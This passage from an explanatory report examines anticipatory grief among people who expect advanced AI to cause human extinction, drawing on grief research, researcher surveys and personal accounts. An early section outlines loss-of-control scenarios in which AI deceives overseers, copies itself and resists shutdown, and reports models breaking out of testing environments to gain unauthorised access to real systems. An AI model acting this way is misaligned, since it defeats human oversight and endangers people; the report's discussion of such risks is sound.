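# Anticipatory Grief over an Expected AI Catastrophe

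## What anticipatory grief is and who expects an AI catastrophe

Anticipatory grief is the grief a person feels before an expected loss. Clinicians and researchers mostly use the term for the relatives of people with a terminal illness, and sometimes for dying patients. Some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now describe a similar feeling because they expect advanced AI to kill humanity or leave it permanently without control over its future. Some of them call this feeling mourning.

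Researchers distinguish between several terms that people often use interchangeably. Grief is the emotional, mental and bodily response to losing something that matters to a person. The loss need not be of a human being. A man who sleeps badly and cannot concentrate for weeks after his factory closes is grieving. Mourning is what a person does, alone or with others, to adapt to a loss, such as sorting a dead husband's clothes. Bereavement is the state of having lost someone to death, whatever the person feels about it, so a son whose estranged father has died is bereaved even if he feels nothing. Anticipatory grief is grief over an expected loss, such as that of a daughter who cries in the hospice car park while her mother is still alive inside.

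No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has been bereaved by one. Whether people can already grieve over one depends on what anticipatory grief is, which researchers have debated for decades.

### From wartime families to the hospice

The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann introduced the idea of anticipatory grief in 1944, in *Symptomatology and Management of Acute Grief*. Most of the paper concerns people whose relatives had died, but Lindemann also saw grief in people whose husbands or sons had left for the war and might not come back. These relatives went through the phases of grief in advance. They dwelt on the absent man, pictured the ways he might die and worked out how they would live without him. One wife did this so completely that she wanted a divorce when her husband came home alive.

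Lindemann thought the reaction could protect a family against the shock of a sudden death notice. His remark led to the hypothesis that grieving before a death reduces grief after it, which made the concept attractive to clinicians. The reasoning is that a family with warning can settle old quarrels, say goodbye, divide up the dying person's roles and plan for the time afterwards. They also rehearse the loss in their minds, so they have partly adapted by the time it comes. In 1974 Irving Blank proposed an extreme version of the hypothesis, suggesting that a relative might complete the grieving during a long illness and feel little distress after the death. This version assumes, though it is far from obvious, that a loss brings a more or less fixed amount of grief and that any grieving done early reduces what remains.

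Terminal illness became the usual setting for the idea. Lindemann's example was a soldier's wife who did not know whether she would lose her husband, whereas the wife of a man with advanced lung cancer knows she will, and often nurses him until he dies. The term also came to cover dying patients, whose grief over their own death and the losses it will bring is also called preparatory grief. People who expect an AI catastrophe fit none of these cases exactly. Like the soldier's wife, they don't know whether the loss will come, but they expect to die themselves if it does. Findings about hospice families therefore apply to them only in part.

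The word "anticipatory" was also disputed. In 1988 the clinical psychologist Therese Rando called "anticipatory grief" a misnomer, though she thought the phenomenon was real. Lindemann had described a reaction to a future death, whereas Rando stressed the losses already under way during an illness, such as the patient's strength, role in the family and sometimes personality. *Anticipatory grief and experience of providing at-home palliative care* (Bilić, Skokandić and Puljak, 2022) reports interviews with eight people in Zagreb who were caring for a dying spouse. One, a 38-year-old woman, said that illness had changed her husband's character so much that she seemed to have a different person beside her. She still hoped he would improve. Her grief, if that is the right word, was for a husband she had in one sense already lost, and she could feel it without accepting that he would die.

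Bilić and colleagues cite a definition of anticipatory grief that covers both kinds of case, "any grief occurring prior to a loss". It does not require the loss to be a death or specify how likely the loss must be. The term is therefore easy to apply to AI, but for the same reason applying it tells us very little.

### Fulton's doubts and the newer term

According to Bilić and colleagues, Robert Fulton, a sociologist who studied death and bereavement, had serious reservations about the value of "anticipatory grief" and "anticipatory mourning" for theory or practice. Even if relatives suffer badly before a death, one can still ask whether the label helps a researcher predict how a widow will fare or helps a nurse decide what to do for her.

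The literature lends the doubt some support. In a 2022 systematic review, Jonathan Singer and colleagues counted more than 18 terms and over 30 definitions for the grief of family members before a death. Fewer than 15 per cent of the studies used the definitions of early theorists such as Lindemann or Rando. One team may be measuring sadness about the coming death while another measures exhaustion and loss of companionship in the present, so their results may conflict only because they measured different things.

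Many researchers therefore now use the term "pre-loss grief" for grief symptoms measured before a death. The term specifies when the symptoms occur, but not what they are about or whether they help later. Kjaergaard Nielsen and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and did not confirm that early grieving eases bereavement. They proposed dropping "anticipatory grief" and referring instead to loss and grief during caregiving. They also distinguished grief from preparedness, meaning how ready a relative feels for the death, so a person can grieve a great deal and still feel quite unready.

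For an expected AI catastrophe, the older term "anticipatory grief" has an advantage over "pre-loss grief." It implies only that someone expects a loss, which is true of these people even if they turn out to be wrong, whereas "pre-loss" implies that the loss will happen.

### What an AI catastrophe would be

In this report, an AI catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced AI. This includes a future in which everyone survives but no human decision ever again makes much difference, though not mass unemployment or a terrible cyberattack from which people recover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe. People might use very capable AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen, or they might lose control of the AI.

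Fear of losing control of AI rests largely on two ideas, both explained in Fortune (2026). Misalignment is the risk that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that show only once the system has more autonomy. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors, so each generation may build the next faster than people could. Together, these ideas suggest a scenario in which a company trains a system with a flaw that nobody notices, the system helps to build a more capable one, and after several rounds the developers can no longer check what they have built. By then the system may be able to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Experts take the self-improvement step seriously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger,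 2026), which drew on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, reported that many leading researchers expect AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution because it could automate AI research.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The figures are not all directly comparable, because some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include disempowerment, and the time horizons vary.

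### Surveys of researchers

The most cited survey, from 2023, asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A mean three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high estimates, and that minority is the first place to look for anticipatory grief. The survey is old for the field, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used it as the human baseline.

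Estimates vary greatly depending on who is asked. Audience members at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question before the event, and their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent. They had chosen to attend, so the figure is little evidence of what experts think, but it does show that high estimates can be common among people drawn to the subject.

AI researchers seem much less worried about extinction when they are asked open questions. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 of them in the summer of 2024 and published the results in 2025. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits. The team also asked what worried the researchers most, without suggesting any answers, and only 3 per cent gave priority to existential risks. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI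 researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the team contrasts this with the prominence of extinction in public debate. The two surveys asked very different questions, but their results seem compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still name disinformation as the main worry.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78 per cent of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Opinion on policy had hardened by late 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving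 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, though researchers can want a slowdown and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the expectation reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two senior colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan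 for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged the industry to slow down, according to SiliconANGLE. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

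Critics suspected that the forecast was marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and a product that might end the world sounds powerful. That suspicion fits badly with Coxon's account. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports him saying that he left two months before any of his equity vested, and he also remarked that executives soften their language in the press and "express fear privately". This doesn't make the forecast correct, but it makes it more plausible that the people who voice it are sincere, which matters more than accuracy for the study of grief.

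Many experts reject the expectation or the way others ask about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions took the viewpoint of people who already believed in the danger. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examined each step of the argument and found no sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resisted correction in the record of 2023 to 2025. That record ends before the summer of 2026, when PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents weaken the claim that nothing of the kind happens,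 but they fell far short of causing extinction.

The surveys measured researchers' probability estimates and worries, and Coxon spoke of fear, so neither shows how many people grieve. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent can be less distressed than someone who puts it at 5 per cent. The remaining questions are whether what some of these people describe is grief or fear, whether it is an illness that needs treatment, and how it affects their relationships, their plans and their ability to keep working on the problem.

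## What people who expect an AI catastrophe say they are mourning

In April 2022 a run of news convinced many people who worried about AI that the outlook had become much worse. Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had studied the danger for about two decades, announced a strategy under the title "Death With Dignity". Ruben Bloom then wrote a short guide for alarmed readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk since 2009, advising them to be gentle with themselves and not to act rashly. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom (2025) stood by that advice but no longer thought it enough for someone who expects to lose "everything and everyone you value" within a decade or two.

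The second guide is mostly about how to live with that expectation, but it begins with a long description of what Bloom thinks he is losing. He says the feeling is most like having a terminally ill loved one with an uncertain but small number of years left. In this comparison, no known treatment works and survival would be a surprise, but unlike most hospice families, he might find or even develop an experimental cure. He then extends the comparison to himself, everyone he loves or ever could love, and everyone they love in turn. Elsewhere in the post, he guesses there is a 3 or 5 per cent chance that things go well.

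A man who nurses his dying wife expects to outlive her. Friends will come to the funeral, and their children will remember her. Bloom expects an AI catastrophe to leave no survivors, and he says he can't even take satisfaction in the thought that the people and things he cares about will carry on.

Bloom has also lost the hope of a much longer life. As a religious boy he believed in an immortal soul, and soon after giving up that belief he came to expect that technology would defeat ageing. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, often share this hope. Bloom thought that he and his family might live for thousands of years, and in a speech at his wedding in 2015 he imagined a world in which lovers never need to die. He now writes that he cries because he doesn't think it will happen. He is not sure he ever strongly felt that he would die at around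 eighty, so expecting to die at all is fairly new to him.

Bloom became a father the year before he wrote the post. He wants to promise his daughter a good life but feels he can't, because he does not know whether she will reach adolescence. His wife wrote the baby a letter hoping they could at least give her a good childhood. He also blames people for the danger, writing that the world is doomed only because they were incapable of holding back. Relatives of cancer patients, by contrast, often have nobody to blame.

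Bloom uses the word grief, and calls grief about the world a chronic kind of pain. Other people with similar expectations describe a wider mix of feelings. One parent in the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, wept after reading a detailed forecast of the next few years of AI. The parent's greatest fear is that their young son might not live to adulthood. One of the parent's friends sometimes cries when he has to think the future through, and another had a couple of months of low mood after AI progressed faster than expected. A third compares it to crossing a very high glass bridge, where he mostly looks ahead but sometimes looks down and feels vertigo. The tears and low mood could be grief, but vertigo is closer to disorientation or fear.

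Luisa Rodriguez hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that address major global problems. In a June 2026 episode, she divided the possible futures into those where catastrophe is unavoidable, those where there is no danger, and those where effort could make a difference. She acts as if she lives in a future where effort matters, and feels sad about the ones where nothing she did could have helped. She is sad about a possibility, whereas Bloom writes as though he has a diagnosis. People in this field do not always mean grief over a catastrophe when they use the word. In the same episode, Rodriguez said she wished she could work as hard as her values seem to demand, and asked her guest whether he had had to deal with the grief of having human limits.

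### Which losses resemble a bereavement

Most of the losses that people describe when they talk about an AI catastrophe fall somewhere between bereavement and disappointment. A bereaved person has to live on after losing someone they had a bond with, as when a woman's sister dies. Disappointment comes from never getting something one wanted. A woman who always wanted a sister and never had one is disappointed in this sense, however sad she may be.

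Grief over one's own death is closest to the preparatory grief of dying patients, since bereavement requires a survivor. Fear of death often accompanies this grief and is easily confused with it. A reader who replied to Bloom first felt mortal at 35, after an illness and a spell of alarming AI news, and then had panic attacks for months. The panic attacks suggest fear, but the reader also missed the earlier state of mind in which death had seemed theoretical, which does sound like a loss.

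The deaths of loved ones come closest to bereavement, because the bonds already exist. Even here extinction is unusual, since the mourner would die too. The parent in the effective altruism community had noticed that the thought of a husband's death hurt slightly less if both of them died, but that this gave no comfort about their son. A widow grieves partly over the life she must now lead alone, which she would be spared if she died with her husband. A parent's grief for a child is largely for the child's sake, over the adulthood the child will not have, and the parent's own death does not make up for that. This may be why young children figure so prominently in both accounts. If the catastrophe instead left everyone alive but without control over the future, people would have to be grieving over something else, such as freedom or a sense of purpose.

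People also mourn the generations who will never live, and they can feel this loss even if they expect humanity to end long after their own death. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) describes how physicists in the 1850s concluded from the second law of thermodynamics that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. In a 1903 essay, the philosopher Bertrand Russell lamented that all human devotion and genius would perish in the death of the solar system. Russell and everyone he knew would have died long before then, so he must have been mourning humanity and what it had made.

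People belong to a humanity that already exists, so grief over its end has something in common with the grief of the last speaker of a language, who has lost a whole community of speakers. But nobody has met or formed a bond with any of the trillions of people who might live in the distant future, so sadness about their absence looks more like disappointment on a vast scale. It also seems to be hard to feel. The parent in the effective altruism community believes that the loss of future value is the worst thing about extinction, but says that their feelings are about one boy.

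Bloom's life of thousands of years is the clearest case of a hoped-for future that nobody ever possessed. By the test of the two sisters, losing it is a disappointment, but he compares the loss to a fire that burns $999,000 of a million dollars in cash, as if the future had already been his. This may be more than a figure of speech, because people do grieve over futures. A couple who learn that they cannot have children may grieve for years over a child who never existed, because they had planned their marriage, their house and their old age around that child. The difference seems to depend on how settled the expectation was. Someone who merely thought life extension would be nice has been disappointed, while Bloom had expected it since his youth and has had to revise how he pictures his own life.

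Some losses have already happened. Rodriguez says that some people who work on these problems have to decide whether to have children in the next few years, delay, or give up the idea, because those years may be the most important of their careers. Others might decide against children because they expect a catastrophe. A woman who makes that choice at 38 will have lost the chance to bear a child by 50, even if the catastrophe never comes. Nobody has died, but the loss is as final as a bereavement, and it may also bring regret because she chose it. Smaller losses include an abandoned career or the ability to picture a child's school years and plan for them. They resemble the losses that Rando saw in families during an illness.

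### Whether the loss is imaginary

The reader who had the panic attacks also disagreed with Bloom, arguing that if dangerous AI was always going to end in extinction, because human institutions were never able to prevent it, then nobody took the good future away and it "was only ever a mirage". The reader added that the transhumanist future needs the same technology that could cause extinction, so it was never clear why people should have treated the good outcome as the likely one.

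Bloom replied that people could have been doomed all along and still have been justified in hoping, given what they knew at the time. He used to think there were many more years to solve the technical and political problems, and rapid progress in AI took that hope away.

His reply seems right, but the objection has a further problem. Some children are born with a fatal genetic disease that doctors discover only years later. A healthy adulthood was never possible for such a child, but nobody would tell the parents that they have nothing to grieve. They have a real child and have lost a future they reasonably expected. The objection has more force against Bloom's thousand-year life, which was always a doubtful expectation, than against his fear for his daughter.

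Other sceptics doubt the forecast. Another reply to Bloom questions the comparison with cancer because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and experts are far from agreeing on how likely one is. An oncologist, by contrast, can consult the records of thousands of earlier patients. A commenter on *Dying with Whimsy*, a post about living with the same expectation, wonders whether the danger is "all overinflated" and people are distressed over nothing.

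The usual answer is that grief depends on what a person believes. A mother who receives a telegram wrongly reporting her son's death grieves until someone corrects it, and her grief is as real as if he had died. Lindemann described a soldier's wife who grieved for a husband who then came home. So the sceptics may be right about AI but wrong to conclude that nobody is grieving. This answer does not show that the grief is reasonable, and it works best when the belief is firm. It is harder to say whether someone can grieve over a loss they think is only possible.

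Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In February 2026, after a safety researcher called Sharma left Anthropic with a public warning, The Independent argued that there was no need to speculate because "the danger is already here". A person could accept this argument about priorities and still mourn. It would count against mourning if people who grieve over extinction did less about present harms as a result, which is possible, since attention is limited. There is no sign of this in Sharma's statement, in which he attributed the peril to a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

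### Grief that other people do not recognise

In 1989 Kenneth Doka, an American professor who studied ageing and death, published a book on what he called disenfranchised grief, grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. They may not recognise the relationship, as when a married man dies and his secret lover can't sit with the family. They may not think the loss important enough, which often happens after a miscarriage or the death of a dog. Or they may assume that the mourner can't grieve, as people sometimes do with small children and adults with intellectual disabilities. Such mourners get little of the help that usually follows a death, such as leave from work or food from neighbours, and some come to doubt that they have any right to be sad.

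People who mourn an expected AI catastrophe fit parts of this description. Their loss has no body, date or ceremony. Rodriguez says that many friends and relatives of people in her field do not understand why those people think the problems are so large, or do not care enough to change their own behavior. The parent in the effective altruism community says there is no social script for such feelings. People worry about sounding extreme if they voice strong feelings, or callous if they stay calm.

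Therapy can go wrong in a similar way. Rodriguez's guest, Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, points out that therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against a frightening thought. This helps a client who fears that a friend's silence means dislike. But a client who has studied AI risk for years has usually weighed the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real, so the exercise may seem dismissive.

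But Doka's idea doesn't fit perfectly. Someone who says "it was only a dog" agrees that the dog is dead but thinks the death matters little, whereas someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone agrees that extinction would matter enormously but denies that it is coming. The doubter is not being unkind, and can still comfort a frightened friend. How isolated people feel also depends on who is around them. In an office full of AI safety researchers, expecting a catastrophe may be so ordinary that someone who doesn't expect one feels left out.

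### When the mourner's employer may help to cause the loss

Some people who expect a catastrophe work for the companies building the most capable systems. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes Hieu Pham, then at OpenAI, who wrote in February, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he told the BBC that the people still there were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Neither man mentions grief in these remarks.

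If employees of AI companies do grieve, their position is odd because they can at least stop contributing to the outcome they mourn. Outsiders may have little sympathy for someone who grieves while drawing a salary from the firm that might produce that outcome. Many employees would answer that rival companies would build the same systems anyway, and that a careful person does more good inside than outside. If they are wrong, their grief resembles that of a driver whose carelessness killed his passenger. It is real but mixed with guilt, and the people around them may not know whether to console them or blame them.

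A simpler explanation for some of this distress could be what nurses call moral distress, which they feel when they believe they know the right thing to do but their workplace prevents them from doing it. An employee who thinks the company should slow down but has no power to slow it could feel this without grieving. Leaving the company might relieve moral distress, but it would do much less for grief because the expected loss would remain.

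At least one departure involved something like mourning. Axios reports that an Anthropic researcher, the Sharma mentioned in The Independent's article, left in February partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". Writing poems can be a way to adapt to a loss, but wanting to write about the state of the world does not by itself mean that the writer is in mourning.

### How many people are distressed

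Press reports from the autumn of 2026 show that distress over AI had become common enough for employers and therapists to notice. On 22 September the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, had taken leave or sought counselling because of mental health difficulties. The report drew on four people with knowledge of the matter, according to *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper's account of it. The four cited both the intense testing before each new release and the speed at which AI was spreading and improving. Exhausting deadlines alone could explain much of this. Stress leave is not evidence of grief, since an employee can need it without expecting a catastrophe.

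The New York Times followed on 1 October with a report on therapists. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Silicon Valley therapist Candice Thompson from that report. Thompson said that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry, and that she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Her clients described fears, but anxiety about a danger, like stress leave, is not evidence of grief.

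The most detailed figures come from a survey that Greenberg's team ran for the 80,000 Hours episode. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They worked on AI, animal welfare and other causes. The median respondent picked six psychological difficulties from a list.

| Difficulty or effect | Share of respondents |
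|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's position | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| At least moderate harm to effectiveness or productivity | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Smaller shares reported hopelessness or depression (29 per cent) and fear of death (22 per cent), which are closer to the subject of Bloom's post than trouble switching off. Greenberg did not list grief among the common difficulties. Even the guilt seems to have had little to do with loss, since Rodriguez mainly discusses guilt about resting while there is still work to do.

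People who were already struggling may have been more likely to answer, and the survey had no comparison group. Young academics, few of whom expect the world to end, also develop imposter syndrome and burnout from long hours, insecure jobs and competition for status. Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described clients who were excited at first to have found important work, then felt a constant low-level sense of emergency, and eventually burned out. Grief could be present at any stage, but people can burn out this way without it.

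Fear of AI extends well beyond the AI field. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports an October survey in which Americans' fear of AI outranked their fear that people they love would die. None of these surveys and press reports measures grief. To measure it, researchers would have to ask people what they feel they have lost, how often they long for it, and whether the sorrow persists when they are not afraid.

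## Whether a loss that may never happen can be grieved

A sceptic can believe everything that Bloom and others report about their feelings and still deny that any of it is grief. The argument is short:

1. Grief is a response to a loss that has already happened.
2. No AI catastrophe has happened.
3. So nobody is grieving over one, and people who think they are must be feeling something else, probably fear or sadness.

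The second premise is plainly true, and ordinary usage supports the first. Kelly (2016) observes in *Grief* that philosophers who study grief agree that a griever grieves over the irreversible loss of someone deeply loved. Some other emotions are also possible only before or only after an event. A woman waiting for a biopsy result can be afraid of it, but she can't be relieved about it until it comes. It is fair to ask why grief, unlike relief, should be possible in advance.

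The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that the catastrophe is the only loss these people could be responding to.

### Whether grief needs a past event

In 1989, the philosopher Donald Gustafson gave a strict account of grief, which Cholbi (2016) describes and rejects in *Grief's Rationality, Backward and Forward*. On Gustafson's account, a man who grieves for his brother believes that his brother is dead and wants him not to be. No action could satisfy that desire, and the pain of grief comes from being unable to do anything about it. A researcher who expects an AI catastrophe also wants it not to happen, but she may think that her work could help to prevent it. Her belief and her desire don't clash, so by Gustafson's standard she is not grieving.

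Gustafson did allow for some doubt about the loss. Ratcliffe, Richardson and Millar (2023), in *On the Appropriateness of Grief to Its Object*, quote him as saying that the person may be "almost certainly lost or permanently separated" from the griever. That would cover the mother of a sailor whose ship has gone down with no word of survivors, but not obviously the mother of a sailor who is about to leave on a dangerous voyage. Cholbi mainly objects that the account makes all grief irrational, because every griever wants something she believes is impossible, whereas most people think some grief is a healthy response to a death.

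Grief that follows no event is a better test of the first premise. In 2020 and 2021 a team at the University of York invited people to describe their experiences of bereavement. Of the 265 who replied, 29 wrote instead about not having children. Some of the 29 also mentioned miscarriages or failed fertility treatment, but they said their grief was about childlessness itself, which has no date. One called it "the death of a future life". In *Grief over Non-Death Losses*, Ratcliffe and Richardson (2023) use these replies to argue that the object of grief is the loss of possibilities around which people had organised their lives. On this view, a widow also grieves over lost possibilities, such as the retirement she and her husband had planned and the conversations they would have had about it.

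This could make grief too common, because people lose possibilities every day. Ratcliffe and Richardson answer with the example of someone who accidentally throws away a winning lottery ticket. The regret may last for years, but it is not grief if the person had never built a life around winning. An academic whose grant application fails is normally only disappointed, but could grieve over a run of failures that ends a career. Losing a possibility is a cause for grief only if that possibility helps to make someone who she is.

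The sceptic therefore needs to amend the first premise, and could do so by saying that grief is a response to possibilities that a person believes are gone, whether or not any event took them away. The childless women fit this premise because they believed that the possibility of having a child had gone. A 50-year-old who wanted to bear a child knows that she won't, whereas nobody knows that humanity has no future. The amended premise would still allow for grief in someone who thinks the future is lost, but not in someone who thinks it is only in danger.

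Hospice families seem to grieve across this gap, but it is unclear how much of their grief is about the future. Like Rando, Ratcliffe thinks that much of what they grieve over has gone already. In a passage quoted in McCarroll and Yan's *Mourning a death foretold* (2024), he writes that people who know someone has little time left recognise that certain possibilities have been extinguished. For example, a couple may both know, while the husband is still alive, that they will not go walking in the Alps again. Varga and Gallagher, in *Anticipatory-Vicarious Grief*, hold instead that anticipatory grief is mostly about the loss the death will bring. The difference matters for grief over an AI catastrophe. A healthy father with a healthy daughter has lost much less so far than the wife of a dying man, so on Ratcliffe's view he has less to grieve over.

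Some people who expect a catastrophe have given up careers or the hope of children, and the sceptic's second premise does not apply to those losses. But a woman who stays childless because she fears AI is grieving over the children she won't have, rather than over the catastrophe she expects. Her loss also has to be lasting. Many people who had not been bereaved said they grieved during the Covid-19 pandemic, and *Grief and the non-death losses of Covid-19* (Richardson and Millar, 2022) discusses the objection that many of those losses were temporary. The same objection could be raised about a 30-year-old who has postponed having children until the outlook is clearer.

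### Who would suffer the loss

Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, links grief to what Christine Korsgaard called a practical identity, the description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Being a psychiatrist, a Muslim or Ella's friend can be part of one. In a later paper, *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness*, Cholbi argues that people grieve for those in whom they have invested their practical identities. That investment can come from love, admiration or hope, which is why parents can grieve over a miscarriage. News that a storm has killed thousands of strangers brings distress or anger, but Cholbi does not count these as grief.

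By this standard Bloom's daughter is the sort of person someone can grieve for, but eight billion strangers are not. It is harder to say whether someone who has spent her working life on the long-term future of humanity can grieve for its loss. Extinction would destroy much of her practical identity, which can include a cause or a profession, but Cholbi's theory is about the deaths of particular people. In the 2016 paper he says that his analysis broadly applies to losses such as divorce and unemployment, and that arguing over whether to call them grief has little philosophical point. He might say the same about the loss of a cause.

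Cholbi allows for grief before a death. McCarroll and Yan quote his explanation that people can predict the future and react emotionally to their predictions. The difficulty is what grief over human extinction could achieve. On his account, the griever has lost a relationship as it was, and grieving helps her work out who she is without it. A widower, for example, has to learn to live as someone who is no longer a husband. Nobody would be left to adjust after extinction, so any adjustment would have to concern the time before it, as when a father who expects only ten more years saves less for his daughter's university fees and takes her camping more often.

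Varga and Gallagher use the term "anticipatory-vicarious grief" for what a healthy person may feel when she reflects that she will one day die. It is anticipatory because the death lies ahead, and vicarious because they think it concerns what her death will do to other people. Like Epicurus, they argue that being dead can't harm the dead, because there is no time at which the dead person exists and is worse off. The only harm left to grieve is the harm to her children, her friends and anyone else whose practical identity depends on her.

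This kind of grief would have no object in a catastrophe that kills everyone at once, because a mother's death can't harm a son who dies in the same minute. By the argument from Epicurus, the son's own death doesn't harm him either, though few parents would find that persuasive. The usual reply to Epicurus is that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would have had. Varga and Gallagher reject this reply, mainly because they can't say when the harm would take place. But if the reply is right, the son loses his adulthood, and his mother can feel ordinary anticipatory grief over that loss.

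Their account is more useful for separating grief from sadness. They imagine a man whose former partner has brought up his child without ever mentioning him. He may feel sad that he will die without playing any part in the child's life, but they deny that this is grief, because the child does not depend on him. By the same reasoning, concern for people who might live in the year 3000 looks like sadness.

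A parent's grief for a child fits best with the theory of lost possibilities, because that theory doesn't require the griever to lose anything herself. Richardson (2024), in *Shared emotion without togetherness*, describes a parent who learns of the death of a child they never expected to see again, perhaps because of an adoption. Such a parent may grieve entirely over the life the child will not have. Richardson adds that a close-knit group can grieve together over possibilities on which its shared identity depended, even if its members feel quite different things. A small circle of friends who had built their lives around a hopeful view of technology could grieve in this way, but humanity is too large and too loosely connected to do so.

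Richardson also describes grief as a process that tends towards an end, in which the griever recognises what has gone and adjusts her expectations and habits to its absence. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the catastrophe can still be prevented. A researcher who had fully adjusted to extinction would have no reason to keep working against it, so if she keeps working, she doesn't believe the future is gone. Her grief, if it is grief, can't finish in the usual way while the outcome is open.

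### Scheffler on the people who live after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to think that people who expect extinction lose something now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects that most people would be appalled, and that many would lose interest in what they had been doing. For example, someone working on a cancer cure that is decades away would have little reason to continue.

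Part of the horror would come from children and friends dying early, so Scheffler considers a second case, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but humanity has become infertile. He conjectures that even then people would lose confidence in the worth of much that they do, including activities with no obvious link to the future, such as scholarship and art. People mostly carry on happily knowing that they themselves will die. If they could not do so knowing that humanity will die out, then the existence of future strangers matters more to them, in at least one respect, than their own survival.

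If Scheffler is right, a historian who becomes convinced that AI will end humanity soon has already lost something, because she can no longer think of her book as a contribution to a long conversation. Her loss comes close to what Ratcliffe and Richardson mean by the loss of a possibility that holds a life together. Scheffler's view also gives people a stake in future generations that they lack on Cholbi's account, because a person can depend on having successors without having a bond with any of them.

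Harry Frankfurt objected, in a reply printed with Scheffler's lectures, that many things would keep their value, such as beautiful music and the company of a friend. Susan Wolf brought up the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding. People find him funny, although he is right that humanity will end eventually. Wolf asked why an end in a few decades should make homework pointless if an end in billions of years doesn't.

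The boy's case does not seem to refute Scheffler about long projects. A cure that needs 30 years of work is worth starting if humanity has a million years left and pointless if it has ten. Still, Frankfurt's examples do show that expecting extinction would not make everything in a life pointless. A nurse's work relieving pain this afternoon is just as worthwhile if extinction is coming. Scheffler was also guessing how people would react, and he asked about an extinction that was certain. Rodriguez acts as if her efforts matter because she believes they may, so she has not lost what the cancer researcher in Scheffler's story has lost.

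### Grief at 5, 50 and 95 per cent

McCarroll and Yan think that grief over a future event, unlike grief over a death that has already happened, depends on how probable the event seems. They argue that such grief relies on mental time travel, the ability to relive one's own past and imagine one's own future in detail. A woman remembers cooking with her husband before he fell ill, pictures herself eating alone, and grieves now. But people can picture disasters without being much affected by them, so to grieve she must also think his death is likely.

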